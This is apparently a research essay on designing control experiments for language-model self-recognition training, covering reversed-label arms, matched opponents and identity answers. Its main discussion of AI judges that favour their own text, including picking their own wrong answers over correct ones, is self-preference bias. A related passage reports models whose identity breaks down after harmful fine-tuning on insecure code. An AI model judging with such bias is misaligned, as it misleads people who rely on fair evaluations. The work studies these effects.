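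A researcher could adapt *AwarenessBench* by replacing the person with another model, then test models from both arms. A general improvement in telling authors apart should help models from both arms match new texts to the right entity, but only a change in how a model links a style to itself should help it identify which entity it is.

### The same boundary with the answer flipped

The named-opponent arm, which looks like the simplest control, reuses the self-recognition pairs but changes the question to which summary Claude wrote and swaps the correct answer digit in each pair. Every pair still contains Qwen's own text, so Qwen can still learn what distinguishes its summaries from Claude's.

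Suppose that Qwen computes a score *s* for each pair, which is positive when Summary 1 looks more like its own writing and Summary 2 looks more like Claude's. The function σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) turns the score into a probability. Qwen could answer both questions from the same score:

p("1" | which did you write?) = σ(*s*)

p("1" | which did Claude write?) = σ(−*s*)

When Qwen's summary comes first, the correct reply is "1" to the question about Qwen and "2" to the question about Claude. The losses are −log σ(*s*) and −log(1 − σ(−*s*)), which are equal because 1 − σ(−*s*) = σ(*s*). If *s* is 2, both losses are about 0.13. Training on either question lowers the loss by raising *s*, so either question can teach the same boundary between the two authors.

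A real network may not handle the two questions so neatly, but the possibility that it does is enough to undermine the control. If self-recognition and named-opponent training raised self-preference equally, the reason could be that the learner's own text makes no difference, or that both arms trained on it. Using two outside models in the control arm removes this ambiguity, because the learner then never trains on its own summaries in that arm.

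The named-opponent arm is still useful as an addition. It uses the same texts as the self-recognition arm, so the two can't differ in text length, quality or subject. Any difference in their effects would have to come from the question or from which of the two texts the model learns to choose.

### A single opponent

Self-recognition training has the converse problem when the opponent never changes. Tagade and colleagues used Claude 2.1 as the opponent in all 2,000 pairs, so a model could get every pair right by rejecting Claude's summary, without learning anything about its own.

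The cue for this could be trivial. In the Radcliffe example, every line of GPT-4.1's summary ends with a full stop, and none of Claude 2.1's does. If the other summaries follow this pattern, a model could succeed by checking the punctuation. Panickssery and colleagues guarded against such cues by giving all the summaries the same style of punctuation and initial capitals. Testing on new articles doesn't reveal the problem, because Claude's summaries of them are likely to have the same style. Tagade and colleagues recommend that future experiments use other comparison models and show more than two texts at a time.

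Programs that detect machine-written text have a similar weakness. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) found that detectors were very accurate on the kind of data used to train them but much less reliable on other datasets and text from other models. Two detectors trained on different datasets had each learned the peculiarities of their own dataset instead of general signs of machine authorship. One relied mainly on the variety of parts of speech, and the other on features such as the number of paragraphs and how much the text could be compressed.

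Switching to pairs of outside models doesn't remove the fixed-opponent problem and can make the comparison more misleading. If Claude is the only opponent in both arms, Qwen could learn to reject Claude's text whether the target is Qwen or Gemini. If researchers then measure self-preference by asking Qwen to choose the better of its own summary and Claude's, self-preference could rise equally in both arms, even though the other-model arm never included Qwen's text. They could wrongly conclude that authorship training in general makes a model favour its own work, when Qwen had only learned to avoid Claude's.

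The remedy is to use several opponents in training. With Claude, GPT and Llama in equal shares, a model that can only reject Claude's text is right on a third of the pairs and has to guess on the rest, for 67 percent accuracy overall. To do better, it has to learn something about the target or the other opponents. Panickssery and colleagues used a mix of opponents, which provides this safeguard.

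Even when trained against several opponents, the model may have learned to reject each of them separately. Researchers can check by testing it against opponents that weren't used in training. A model that has learned to recognise the target should still succeed, while one that has only learned to reject the training opponents should fall towards chance. The second kind of model might do better if a new opponent resembled one from training, so the test should include more than one new opponent. The later tests of self-preference should also use models that were neither target nor opponent in either arm.

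The proposal to train A to recognise B needs the same precautions. If A had only learned to reject Claude's text, it would keep choosing B's summaries over Claude's, no matter how much the harmful training had changed B's.

### Choosing the outside models

If researchers use only outside models that the learner can already tell from itself extremely accurately, the learner has little left to learn in the self-recognition arm. The control depends on whether the texts differ, which researchers can measure without relying on the untrained learner's answers.

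A classifier can identify which model wrote a text. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) collected many models' responses to the same prompts and trained classifiers to identify the source, which they did with high accuracy for a wide range of model combinations. Accuracy stayed high when the prompts specified the length and format of the responses, and shuffling the words hardly reduced it. But the classifier did only slightly better than chance at separating texts that the same model had produced with different sampling strategies (ways of choosing each next word).

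Changing the learner's sampling settings therefore doesn't create a second author. A candidate whose text the classifier often confuses with the learner's would also be a poor choice. High classifier accuracy is less conclusive, because related models can differ in a few obvious habits and share many others. It is safer to avoid models from the learner's developer and any model known to have supplied training data for the learner, although developers don't always disclose where their training data came from.

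For their reversed-label experiment with Qwen 3.0 30B, St. Amand and colleagues rejected GPT-OSS 20B as the target because Qwen could too easily tell that model's text from its own. They chose the larger GPT-OSS 120B instead. In the matched other-model arm, the difficulty depends on how different the target is from the opponents, so researchers can choose outside models that are unlike the learner and still adjust how hard it is to tell those models apart.

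### Matching the two arms

The learner, the outside target and every opponent should respond to the same prompts, under the same instructions and sampling settings. St. Amand and colleagues removed model names from their chat prompts because a name could hint at the author. Both arms can use the same articles and the same opponents' responses, so that only the target's text differs. Responses that name their author should be removed, and punctuation should follow one style.

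The learner's responses should come from the exact version of the model that is about to be trained. Otherwise, "your summary" would refer to text by an earlier version. Tagade and colleagues followed this rule even when the model had already gone through harmful training. The outside models' versions should also be fixed, because a provider may update a model without changing its name.

The two arms should also have the same number of examples, number of repetitions, learning rate and random seeds. Matching only the number of examples isn't enough, because experiments also differ in how often they repeat them. Tagade and colleagues trained on 2,000 examples once each, while St. Amand and colleagues trained on 80 examples per dataset 20 times each. The totals are similar, at 2,000 and 1,600 per dataset, but repetition gives a model more opportunity to memorise individual texts.

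The correct answer must appear exactly as often in the first position as in the second, because models are often sensitive to position. Panickssery and colleagues found that, before any fine-tuning, swapping the order of two summaries reversed GPT-4's preference in 25 percent of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58 percent and Llama 2's in 89 percent. If every training pair appears in both orders, position does not predict the correct answer. Both orders of a pair must be in the training data or both in the test data, or the test will include pairs that the model has already seen.

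Length and quality can be balanced together. Human annotators, or judge models that contribute no text to the experiment, decide which response in each pair is better. The researchers then sort the pairs into four groups, according to whether the target's response is longer or shorter and better or worse, and keep the same number from each. If the smallest group has 300 pairs, this leaves 1,200 in total. Always choosing the longer response, or always choosing the better one, will then be right exactly half the time. The length differences should also be similar in the two arms.

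Judgements of individual responses are better for this than Arena ratings, but ratings can still help narrow the choice of models. When St. Amand and colleagues kept only pairs of models within 20 Arena points of each other, the correlation between a model's rating and its pairwise accuracy fell from 0.58–0.80 to 0.03–0.27, depending on the domain. The restriction seems to have removed much of the quality cue, but it also increased the share of pairs from the same developer. There may be few models that are both close to the learner in quality and unrelated to it.

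Before training, researchers should run both authorship tests and record the probability that the learner gives to the correct digit. A typical probability of 0.75 in one arm and 0.5 in the other would mean initial losses of about 0.29 and 0.69. The learner would have more to learn in the second arm, and its weights would probably change more. Trying several targets and opponents makes it easier to find an other-model task that starts at about the same loss as self-recognition.

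The system prompt should also be the same in both arms. With Qwen2.5-32B, leaving it out would put the learner's name in every example of the other-model arm, because the default prompt contains that name. A short instruction about the reply format is a better starting point. The alternative prompts that a reader suggested to Tagade and colleagues could show whether a difference between the arms depends on how the training introduced the model. They include prompts with no identity or a different one, a prompt that only describes a helpful assistant, and paraphrases of the original.

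The loss should cover only the answer digit, so that Qwen reads Gemini's summaries but isn't trained to produce them. If the loss also covered the summaries, the other-model arm would teach Qwen to write like Gemini, which could change how it answers questions about its identity. *model self identification could be subliminally transferred* reports that training on GPT-4o's output made almost all the base models tested identify as GPT more often. *models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating* finds that this kind of transfer follows the model that wrote the text, even when that model was imitating another.

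After training, both arms need an accuracy test on unseen articles, with separate results for opponents seen in training and new ones. Saving copies of the model at regular intervals during training allows a comparison of the arms at the same accuracy as well as after the same amount of training. Panickssery and colleagues did a limited version of this by training with 2, 10 and 500 articles.

### Differences that remain

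Two arms given the same amount of training may not learn their tasks equally well. On the user-tag pairwise test, St. Amand and colleagues found that Qwen 3.0 30B's accuracy rose by an average of 56 percentage points when it trained on its own text in other formats, but by only 10 when it trained to claim GPT-OSS 120B's text. GPT-OSS 20B showed the opposite pattern, gaining 2 points with its own text and 23 with Qwen's. The comparison is rough because the averages cover different sets of training formats, but it suggests that researchers will often have to choose between matching the number of training steps and matching the final accuracy. Reporting both comparisons is best. If the arms differ in the same direction in both, the difference is unlikely to be due to longer training or better learning of the task.

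Quality is also hard to match fully. Researchers can use outside judges to choose pairs so that the target's text is better in half of them, but a learner that picks the better text will rely on its own judgement of quality. If it already favours its own style, this heuristic will give the correct answer more often in the self-recognition arm. Researchers could balance the pairs by the learner's own preferences instead, but they would then have to discard many of the pairs in which it favours its own text, which would remove part of the self-preference they want to study.

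Researchers also cannot fully match the learner's familiarity with the texts. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that models trained as assistants are generally less uncertain about the next word when they read their own text than when they read other models'. The other model's texts can match the learner's in length and quality, but not in how predictable the learner finds them. The other arm also has no equivalent of the word "you", which earlier training has connected with the learner's character. Matching the arms on starting accuracy may hide these differences, since the learner could reach 60 percent through familiarity with its own text in one arm and through knowledge of Gemini's reputation in the other.

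The arms also differ because the learner changes during training, while the other model stays fixed. *Strangers to Themselves* describes a similar problem with models trained to predict their own behaviour. The training also changed that behaviour, so accuracy against the original answers overstated how well the models could predict themselves. After self-recognition training, researchers should therefore test the learner on both its old summaries and newly written ones. If it recognises the new ones more easily, they may have become more distinctive. Giving the same pairs to a fixed classifier would show how much of the improvement comes from the text.

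A researcher could avoid some of these mismatches by keeping the target fixed and changing the learner. In *Looking Inward*, one model learned to predict its own behaviour and a second model learned to predict the first model's behaviour, with the same number and mix of examples. The model predicting itself was more accurate in every case. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) made a similar comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, training each on claims about its own behaviour and on claims about the other's, and found no advantage for self-prediction. This design allows identical training data but requires different learners, and one may be better at the task. Having each model serve as both learner and target helps to separate a difference in ability from the effect of a model learning about itself.

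## Does self-preference follow the self or the trained answer?

St. Amand and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the full control. They trained models to claim their own text and, in separate runs, to claim another model's text as their own, then used the trained models as judges. Two of the three models that learned to claim their own text came to rank it higher, and both models that learned to claim another model's text came to rank that text higher. They infer that preference follows authorship, but a judge that had only learned which kind of text to choose would have ranked the texts the same way.

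### Learning to claim their own text

The fine-tuned models were Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3.0 30B. Each run used 100 examples from one domain, 80 for training and 20 for validation. Each model made 20 passes through the training examples in batches of 16, which is only 100 weight updates, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

Each learner had seven runs. Four used open-ended chat, one in each of the four formats. The other three used user-tag pairs of how-to summaries, answers to safety questions and code. The researchers then tested each trained model on the formats or domains its run had left out.

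Recognition usually improved, but the gains varied widely. On assistant-tag pairs, Qwen's accuracy rose by an average of 50 percentage points after training in other formats, while Llama and GPT-OSS each gained 7. Transfer between domains was also uneven. Llama gained 54 points on safety questions and nothing on code, whereas Qwen lost 28 points on safety questions and gained 33 on code. St. Amand and colleagues conclude that the models mostly learned features that generalise, not shortcuts tied to one format.

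The training also changed the models' answers about quality. On the pairwise quality question, the share of pairs in which a model chose its own text rose by a median of 0.25 (for example, from 0.50 to 0.75). The average increase was 0.47 for Qwen, 0.31 for Llama and only 0.05 for GPT-OSS. In the individual test, where a model judges whether a single response meets its own standards, the median increase was 0.07.

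A more realistic test used AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 varied instructions on which language models judge each other's responses. Each judge ranked all the models' responses, including those its own model had written before the fine-tuning. The responses stayed the same, so any change in their rank had to come from the judge. A shift of +0.76 means that the judge ranked its own text 0.76 places higher on average, for example at 3.24 instead of 4.

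GPT-OSS moved its own text up by that amount after training on user-tag pairs of chat responses, and Qwen moved its own up by 0.45. Training on individual chat responses produced smaller shifts of 0.14 and 0.37. The assistant-tag formats and the other domains had weaker and less consistent effects. But Llama's own text fell in the ranking after five of the seven runs, even though Llama chose it more often in pairs. St. Amand and colleagues suggest that this is noise, or that a model this small has trouble carrying a two-way choice over to a ranking.

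The new rankings were not compared with the old ones for accuracy. The shifts do not necessarily show bias, because a judge that had underrated its own text would also rank it higher if its judgement improved.

### Learning to claim another model's text

In the reversed-label arm, GPT-OSS 20B learned to claim text by Qwen 3.0 30B, and Qwen 3.0 30B learned to claim text by GPT-OSS 120B. Each learner had been trained against the same outside model when it learned to claim its own text, so the two arms used the same contrast with opposite answers. Llama had no reversed-label run.

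St. Amand and colleagues reasoned that teaching a model to claim another model's text should redirect its preference to that text if preference tracks authorship, but not if it tracks style alone. After training on user-tag pairs, GPT-OSS ranked Qwen's text 1.14 places higher, and Qwen ranked GPT-OSS 120B's text 0.33 places higher.

The table below shows how far each learner's preference moved towards the text it had learned to claim. Except in Llama's row, the ranks come from training on user-tag pairs of chat responses. The last two columns are averages over the chat runs, with four runs for a learner's own text and two for another model's.

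| Learner | Text it learned to claim | AlpacaEval rank | Pairwise quality question | Individual quality question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Its own | Down after five of seven runs | +0.31 | +0.17 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Its own | +0.76 | +0.05 | +0.12 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen 3.0 30B's | +1.14 | +0.52 | +0.36 |
| Qwen 3.0 30B | Its own | +0.45 | +0.47 | +0.05 |
| Qwen 3.0 30B | GPT-OSS 120B's | +0.33 | +0.08 | 0.00 |

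The results for GPT-OSS count against the idea that training only makes a model better at telling styles apart, and so lets it act on an existing preference for its own text. That improvement would have helped GPT-OSS identify its own text and rank it higher, whichever text the training had marked as correct.

St. Amand and colleagues report only the rank of the claimed text after the reversed training, not the rank of GPT-OSS's own text. The ranks in a list always have the same total, so if Qwen's text climbed 1.14 places, the other texts must have dropped a combined 1.14 places. In a list of ten models, GPT-OSS's own text could account for the whole drop, or each of the nine texts other than Qwen's could have dropped about 0.13 places.

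The pairwise quality question is a better measure of self-preference. If the test pairs set Qwen's responses against GPT-OSS's, as the training pairs did, then GPT-OSS's 52-point increase in choosing Qwen's responses is also a 52-point drop in choosing its own. The same reasoning gives a drop of only 8 points for the Qwen learner.

The results also show no sign of an advantage for a learner's own text. GPT-OSS raised Qwen's text more than its own, and Qwen raised its own text more than GPT-OSS 120B's, so Qwen's text gained more both times. That text may be easier to pick out. The judges may also have preferred it before training, in which case the training reinforced an existing preference. The starting ranks matter too, because text ranked near the bottom has more room to rise.

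These comparisons are uncertain because St. Amand and colleagues report no repeat runs with other random seeds. Llama's results were so erratic that a shift of 0.33 places could be chance. A shift of 1.14 places is less likely to be chance, but it comes from one learner.

### Two readings of the reversed result

The reversed-label arm shows that a judge can come to favour a text it didn't write. The judge's preference shifted towards the text that training rewarded it for picking, which has two possible explanations. On the authorship reading, GPT-OSS now identifies Qwen's text as its own and favours whatever it identifies as its own. On the trained-answer reading, GPT-OSS has learned to pick text with Qwen's features and keeps doing so when the question changes from "which did you write?" to "which is better?".

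St. Amand and colleagues treat authorship and style as competing explanations for self-preference, and they assume that a judge's taste in style stays the same. But training that rewards a model 80 times per pass for choosing Qwen's style could change its taste. The model would then shift its preference to Qwen's text even if it had no belief about who wrote it.

The trained-answer reading fits the finding that user-tag pairs, the training format closest to judging, had the largest effects. If training had mainly changed which text the model takes to be its own, assistant-tag training, which puts the text in the model's own previous turns, should arguably have had at least as large an effect, but its effect was smaller. However, assistant-tag training may have had less effect because it taught the models less about authorship.

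The Qwen learner fits neither reading well. After reversed training on pairs of chat responses, it identified GPT-OSS 120B's text as its own 75 percentage points more often on how-to summaries and 95 points more often on safety questions. A 95-point rise requires a starting rate of 5 percent or less. Qwen could therefore already tell the two models' text apart on safety questions, perhaps because GPT-OSS 120B refuses most of them, and the training reversed its answer.

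Yet on the pairwise quality question, Qwen chose GPT-OSS 120B's text only 8 points more often on average. The rise should have been larger under either reading, because a model would favour this text whether it prefers whatever text it claims as its own or applies one learned choice to every question. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the quality test appears to have used chat responses and the average includes a run in the individual format. But they suggest that Qwen learned a new answer to the authorship question without applying it much to the quality question.

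Both of the trained arms ask "which did you write?", so a learner that chooses a text also claims it. Naming the other model in the question separates the two, because GPT-OSS can then learn to choose Qwen's text without claiming it. These are the predictions with GPT-OSS as the learner:

| Training question | Texts in each pair | Correct text | Authorship reading | Trained-answer reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
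| Which did you write? | GPT-OSS's and Qwen's | GPT-OSS's | GPT-OSS's text rises | GPT-OSS's text rises |
| Which did you write? | GPT-OSS's and Qwen's | Qwen's | Qwen's text rises | Qwen's text rises |
| Which did Qwen write? | GPT-OSS's and Qwen's | Qwen's | Qwen's text stays or falls | Qwen's text rises |
| Which did Qwen write? | Llama's and Qwen's | Qwen's | Qwen's text stays or falls | Qwen's text rises |

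St. Amand and colleagues ran the arms in the first two rows, where the readings predict the same result. Nobody appears to have run the last two, the named-opponent and matched other-model arms, where the readings predict different results. The named-opponent arm differs from the reversed-label arm only in its question, but GPT-OSS still trains on its own text there. The matched other-model arm avoids this. In either arm, replacing "Qwen" with a neutral label such as "Model K" would help to rule out an effect of Qwen's reputation.

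### Do untrained judges favour their own text?

Self-recognition training can amplify a model's preference for its own text only if the model already has one. Panickssery and colleagues found a correlation between self-recognition and self-preference, which suggested that models do have this preference, but several studies from 2026 have found little or none after controlling for text quality.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* removed writing style from the comparison by having models select sentences instead of writing them. Ten models received the same 200 sentences describing events, characters, settings or styles, and each chose the 20 it judged most useful for a story. Each model did this 30 times. A simple classifier still identified which model had made a selection 51 percent of the time, against 10 percent by chance. The ten models then rated all 300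 selections on a seven-point scale without being told which model had made them.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average ratings, by as much as 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly, so the study used a statistical model that accounted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. With all ten judges, a self-preference of 0.18 points remained, but it fell to 0.003 (95 percent interval −0.05 to 0.06) after the researchers excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. An analysis that kept all ten judges but let the size of the preference vary by judge also found no significant effect overall.

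The judges may not have recognised their own selections, even though a classifier often could, so a judge that did recognise its work might still favour it. The result does show that a model's characteristic choices are not enough to make it score its own work higher.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, looked for the same preference in ordinary prose. The data came from a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B described products, research papers and films. Each model then chose between a model's description and a person's. The results fill a table for each subject, with five writers and the same five models as judges. Żatuchin analysed each table with the equation

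*y*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *γ*[*i* = *j*] + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *y*ᵢⱼ is how often judge *j* chose writer *i*'s description over the person's, *μ* is the overall level, *a*ᵢ is the general appeal of writer *i*, *b*ⱼ is judge *j*'s general liking for model-written text, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the remaining variation. The term *γ* applies only when a model judges its own text, so it measures any extra preference for that text. If every judge is tested with every writer, *γ* is the average of the five own-text results minus the average of the other twenty.

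For products, those averages were 0.788 and 0.775, a difference of 0.013. Żatuchin matched the judges to the writers in all 120 possible ways, and 29 of these matchings gave a difference at least as large. The difference was −0.010 for papers and 0.054 for films. Across all three subjects it was 0.019, with an interval from −0.008 to 0.046. The analysis had a 97 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.05, so a preference much larger than that is unlikely in these data, though a smaller one could have been missed.

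The judges did all prefer model-written text. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77 and 95 percent of the time, while people chose GPT-4's descriptions 36 percent of the time. A judge that picks its own text over a person's may therefore be showing only this general preference.

This result is limited because the models are old and never chose directly between their own text and another model's. Żatuchin also runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business. A similar table, from an experiment in which models answered questions using either retrieved passages or passages written by a model, does show a preference of 0.148. But a passage written by a model tends to repeat the answer that model would already give, so the preference could be for passages that agree with the model's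 existing answers.

The same analysis would suit the AlpacaEval rankings. With a table of how every judge ranked every model before and after training, researchers could see whether GPT-OSS moved Qwen's text up by ranking only its own text lower or by ranking every other model's text lower.

*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) avoids judgements of quality by using tasks that a program can check. The tasks come from IFEval, a benchmark with requirements such as writing in capitals or including a certain word. The researchers collected drafts that broke a requirement and, for each one, found a single small edit that fixed the problem without breaking anything else. They then asked two models whether to accept the edit. One had written the draft earlier in the same conversation. The other came from a different model family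 and was seeing the draft for the first time.

If models protect their own writing, they should reject good edits to their own drafts more often than other models do. Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3 percent of good edits, while other models rejected 20.4 percent. The difference was −5.1 percentage points, with an interval from −12.9 to 2.7, and Guey and Bougault say they cannot exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. In all four families, models rejected between 14 and 18 percent of good edits to their own drafts. The other models' rates ranged from 9 to 44 percent, so the difference for each family depended mainly on how strict its comparison models were.

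The models that wrote the original text almost never said they rejected an edit because they preferred the original. A classifier based on GPT-4o-mini labelled 38 of their 39 reasons as a perceived flaw in the edit. The reasons the models gave may not be their actual reasons, and all four were mid-range models doing narrow tasks.

This test would be useful to run after self-recognition training. The model sees one draft and one proposed edit, so a learned habit of choosing between two authors' texts would help it little. If models began to reject more good edits to their own drafts after training to recognise their own text, but not after training to recognise another model's, the change would be hard to explain as a trained answer.

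### Does it matter who the judge thinks wrote the text?

The authorship reading requires a judge to favour text because it takes the text to be its own. A second experiment in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* shows that this can happen. For each judge, the researchers found 40 pairs of selections, one its own and one another model's, that it had rated almost equally in blind ratings. The judge then rated every selection again, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled "another language model". Half of the labels were false, and none named a model.

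Judges rated selections an average of 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale when they were labelled "own" than when they were labelled "other". Whether the judge had actually made the selection changed ratings by 0.02 points, which was not significant. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label. Compared with their blind ratings, six raised their ratings for selections labelled "own" and lowered them for those labelled "other". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro only raised their ratings under the "own" label, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its ratings under the "other" label.

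The effect was smaller and less uniform when the same ten judges rated research proposals. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale and raised the scores for novelty and excitement, but lowered the score for feasibility. In an early pilot by Guey and Bougault, telling models that a draft was theirs barely changed how often they accepted good edits. They accepted 44.3 percent when told the draft was their own and 43.5 percent when told it was another model's, but the pilot had only 35 edits to 11 drafts.

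Belief about authorship can therefore change a judgement even when the belief is false, as it would be if GPT-OSS took Qwen's text for its own. On the authorship reading, GPT-OSS could also rate Qwen's text lower after training with a named question, because it would more often recognise the text as another model's, and several judges mark down text they attribute to another model.

The authorship reading is weakest on AlpacaEval, which has no such labels. GPT-OSS would have to identify Qwen's text as its own, unprompted, while ranking for quality. Training might make it do that, but the ratings without labels give no evidence that untrained judges do.

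Researchers could also use labels to test the two readings without new training. They could repeat the AlpacaEval ranking with GPT-OSS before and after its reversed training, correctly labelling every response with the model that wrote it. If the trained judge had favoured Qwen's text because it identified that text as its own, the labels should remove most of the difference between the two judges. If it had simply learned to choose Qwen's style, most of the difference should remain. The test would work only if the trained judge accepted the labels, which researchers could check by asking it who wrote each response.

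### What in the text does the judge respond to?

Another way to test the authorship reading is to disguise a text so that its author no longer recognises it. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried this with five judges, from Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek-V3. The models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. Each judge then compared its own answer with another model's, in pairs where exactly one was correct. Mahbub and Feng presented every pair in both orders and dropped inconsistent verdicts. They focused on what they call harmful self-preference, where a judge picks its own wrong answer over a correct one.

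In these cases, the judges tended to prefer the answers they identified as their own, with a correlation of 0.63. Mahbub and Feng then had another model replace two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms, which reduced both self-recognition and harmful self-preference. The effect was small in the other judges they give figures for. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, recognised its own answers 76.2 percent of the time before the change and 72.9 percent after. When its own answer was wrong, it chose the correct one 28.3 percent of the time before and 31.4 percent after.

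Thirty human annotators made 2,500 comparisons and found no difference in quality between the original and altered answers, so the synonyms probably didn't make the answers worse. Other models' verdicts on the altered answers also changed much less than those of the model that wrote the originals, so that model evidently had a particular preference for its original wording.

It is less certain whether that appeal depends on recognition. Mistral Small identified its own answers only 8.3 percent of the time before the change and 7.1 percent after it, yet its accuracy when its own answer was wrong rose from 26.8 to 33.5 percent. When Llama 3.3 70B compared its own faulty programs with correct ones by GPT-3.5, restyling the code raised its accuracy from 22.7 to 54.5 percent, while its self-recognition barely moved, from 13.6 to 14.3 percent. Preference can apparently change a good deal without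 much change in recognition, perhaps because judges favour wording that is easy for them to predict.

Mahbub and Feng tried to remove the stylistic difference completely by having the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. But self-recognition and harmful self-preference both went up. The researchers think the judge could no longer go by style and instead chose the answer it agreed with. They also paired each answer with the other model's explanation. The three stronger judges became more willing to accept the correct answer when its explanation was in their own words, while the two weaker ones became less accurate. Agreement and style can both lead a judge to prefer its own text, and their relative strength varies between models.

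The same method would work on a judge that has been trained to identify another model's text as its own. Researchers could alter Qwen's responses, without making them worse, until the trained GPT-OSS no longer identified them as its own, then have it rank them again. If GPT-OSS had favoured the responses because it identified them as its own, they should lose the places they had gained. If they kept those places, GPT-OSS would be favouring them for some other reason.

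## What would change in identity answers and self-reports?

Identity answers and self-reports involve no choice between texts, so they could help explain the reversed-label results. If GPT-OSS answered "I'm Qwen" after learning to pick Qwen's responses as its own, the training would have changed more than how it chooses between texts.

### Scoring the answers

Tagade and colleagues scored each model's 100 answers to "Who are you?" for accuracy and variety. An answer counted as accurate if a program found at least one expected word in it: "GPT", "ChatGPT" or "OpenAI" for GPT-4.1, "Qwen" or "Alibaba" for Qwen2.5-32B, and "Seed", "Doubao" or "Bytedance" for Seed-OSS-36B. To measure variety, they used an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. Answers with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 (identical lists score 1) went into the same group, and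 the variety score is the number of groups.

The group count is a rough measure. One similar pair is enough to merge two groups, so if answer A resembles B and B resembles C, all three are grouped together even if A and C have little in common. The count also ignores group size, so a model that gives one odd answer in 100 scores 2, the same as a model that alternates between two names.

Even so, the two scores together separate a model that has lost a stable identity from one that has adopted a new one. These are made-up results for Qwen:

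| Qwen's 100 answers | Accuracy | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud" every time | 100% | 1 |
| A different name or character most times | Low | Many |
| "I'm Claude, made by Anthropic" every time | 0% | 1 |
| "1" every time | 0% | 1 |

The last two rows have the same scores, so researchers also need to read some answers to tell whether the model has a new identity or is damaged. The word search can also misscore answers. For example, it would count "I'm not ChatGPT" as a correct answer from GPT-4.1.

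### What harmful training did to the answers

Before any fine-tuning, all three models' answers fell into one or two groups at every similarity threshold from 0.70 to 0.95. After harmful training, most models named themselves or their developer less often, and their answers varied much more, in some cases forming dozens of groups. Tagade and colleagues conclude that harmful training usually breaks up a model's identity without replacing it with a coherent malicious one.

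GPT-4.1 was an exception after training on insecure code. Its answers to "Who are you?" stayed largely accurate and uniform, but its self-recognition still fell to near chance. When the researchers added an instruction to respond in a Python string, the answers became unstable. They infer that the training damaged the model's character in a way that ordinary questions don't reveal. The damage may also be specific to coding, since the added instruction makes the conversation more like the training data.

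A model can lose the ability to recognise its own text and still know its name. Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that had received no further training. They asked ten models "Who are you?" ten times each and had GPT-4.1-mini check whether the answer named the right model family. Nine of the ten were right every time, though the same models were poor at identifying their own writing. This is unsurprising if a model learns its name from explicit statements but has to infer its writing style from much less direct evidence. In that case, better self-recognition might not change identity answers at all.

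No published result appears to show how self-recognition training alone affects identity answers and self-reports. Tagade and colleagues report them only for models that had gone through harmful training.

A new experiment would also face a ceiling, because training can't improve the score of a model that already names itself correctly 100 times out of 100. One solution is to train a model whose score could move in either direction, such as GLM 4.5, the exception among Bai and colleagues' ten models, which called itself Claude in half of its answers. Another is to start with a model whose identity answers have already broken down after harmful training. Any harmless training might repair those answers, so the experiment would need the earlier controls (correct advice or general knowledge) as well as the other-model arm.

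### What each arm predicts

Suppose again that Qwen is the learner, Claude is the opponent in the self-recognition arm, and Gemini is the target in the arms that use only outside texts. None of the messages includes a statement of who Qwen is.

| Arm | What the training connects | Expected answer to "Who are you?" |
|---|---|---|
| Self-recognition | "You" with Qwen's style | Qwen, as before |
| Named self | "Qwen" with Qwen's style | Qwen, as before |
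| Reversed-label | "You" with Claude's style | Possibly Claude |
| Random-label | "You" with neither style | Qwen, or a wider variety of names |
| Matched other-model | "Gemini" with Gemini's style | Qwen, as before |
| Reversed-label, outside texts only | "You" with Gemini's style | Possibly Gemini |

These are predictions, not results. Tagade and colleagues report how random-label training affected misalignment, but not whether the models gave different names afterwards.

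An intact learner should answer "Who are you?" the same way after the self-recognition arm as after the matched other-model arm, so the question can't separate the two arms that matter most. It is more useful for comparing the matched other-model arm with the reversed-label arm that uses only outside texts. Both teach Qwen to pick Gemini's summaries over Claude's, and they differ only in whether the training question says "Gemini" or "you". If Qwen began to call itself Gemini only after the "you" version, the claim of authorship would have to be the cause. If it did so after both, practice with Gemini's text would be enough to cause the change.

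The reversed-label prediction depends on Qwen making an inference not stated in the training, by combining what it has just learned (that it wrote these summaries) with what it may already know (that summaries like these come from Gemini). Models can sometimes combine facts this way, which researchers call out-of-context reasoning, but the connection may be too weak to displace a name that earlier training has reinforced many times.

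An experiment therefore needs an arm that should change the model's answer to "Who are you?" if anything can. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on plain statements about what they should count as themselves, then testing them in situations the training had not mentioned. Researchers could adapt this method by training Qwen on statements such as "I am Gemini" for the same number of steps as the other arms. If Qwen still gave its own name, a lack of change in the other arms would mean little.

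Identity answers might also stay the same despite a real change, because the "you" in a question may not refer to a named model. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) used system prompts to give a model different personas and tested which texts each persona would claim as its own. It concludes that self-recognition is recognition of the Assistant, the helpful character that developers shape after initial training. If so, self-recognition training could strengthen the link between "you" and the Assistant's style without changing the name the model gives.

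### Identities assigned by a prompt

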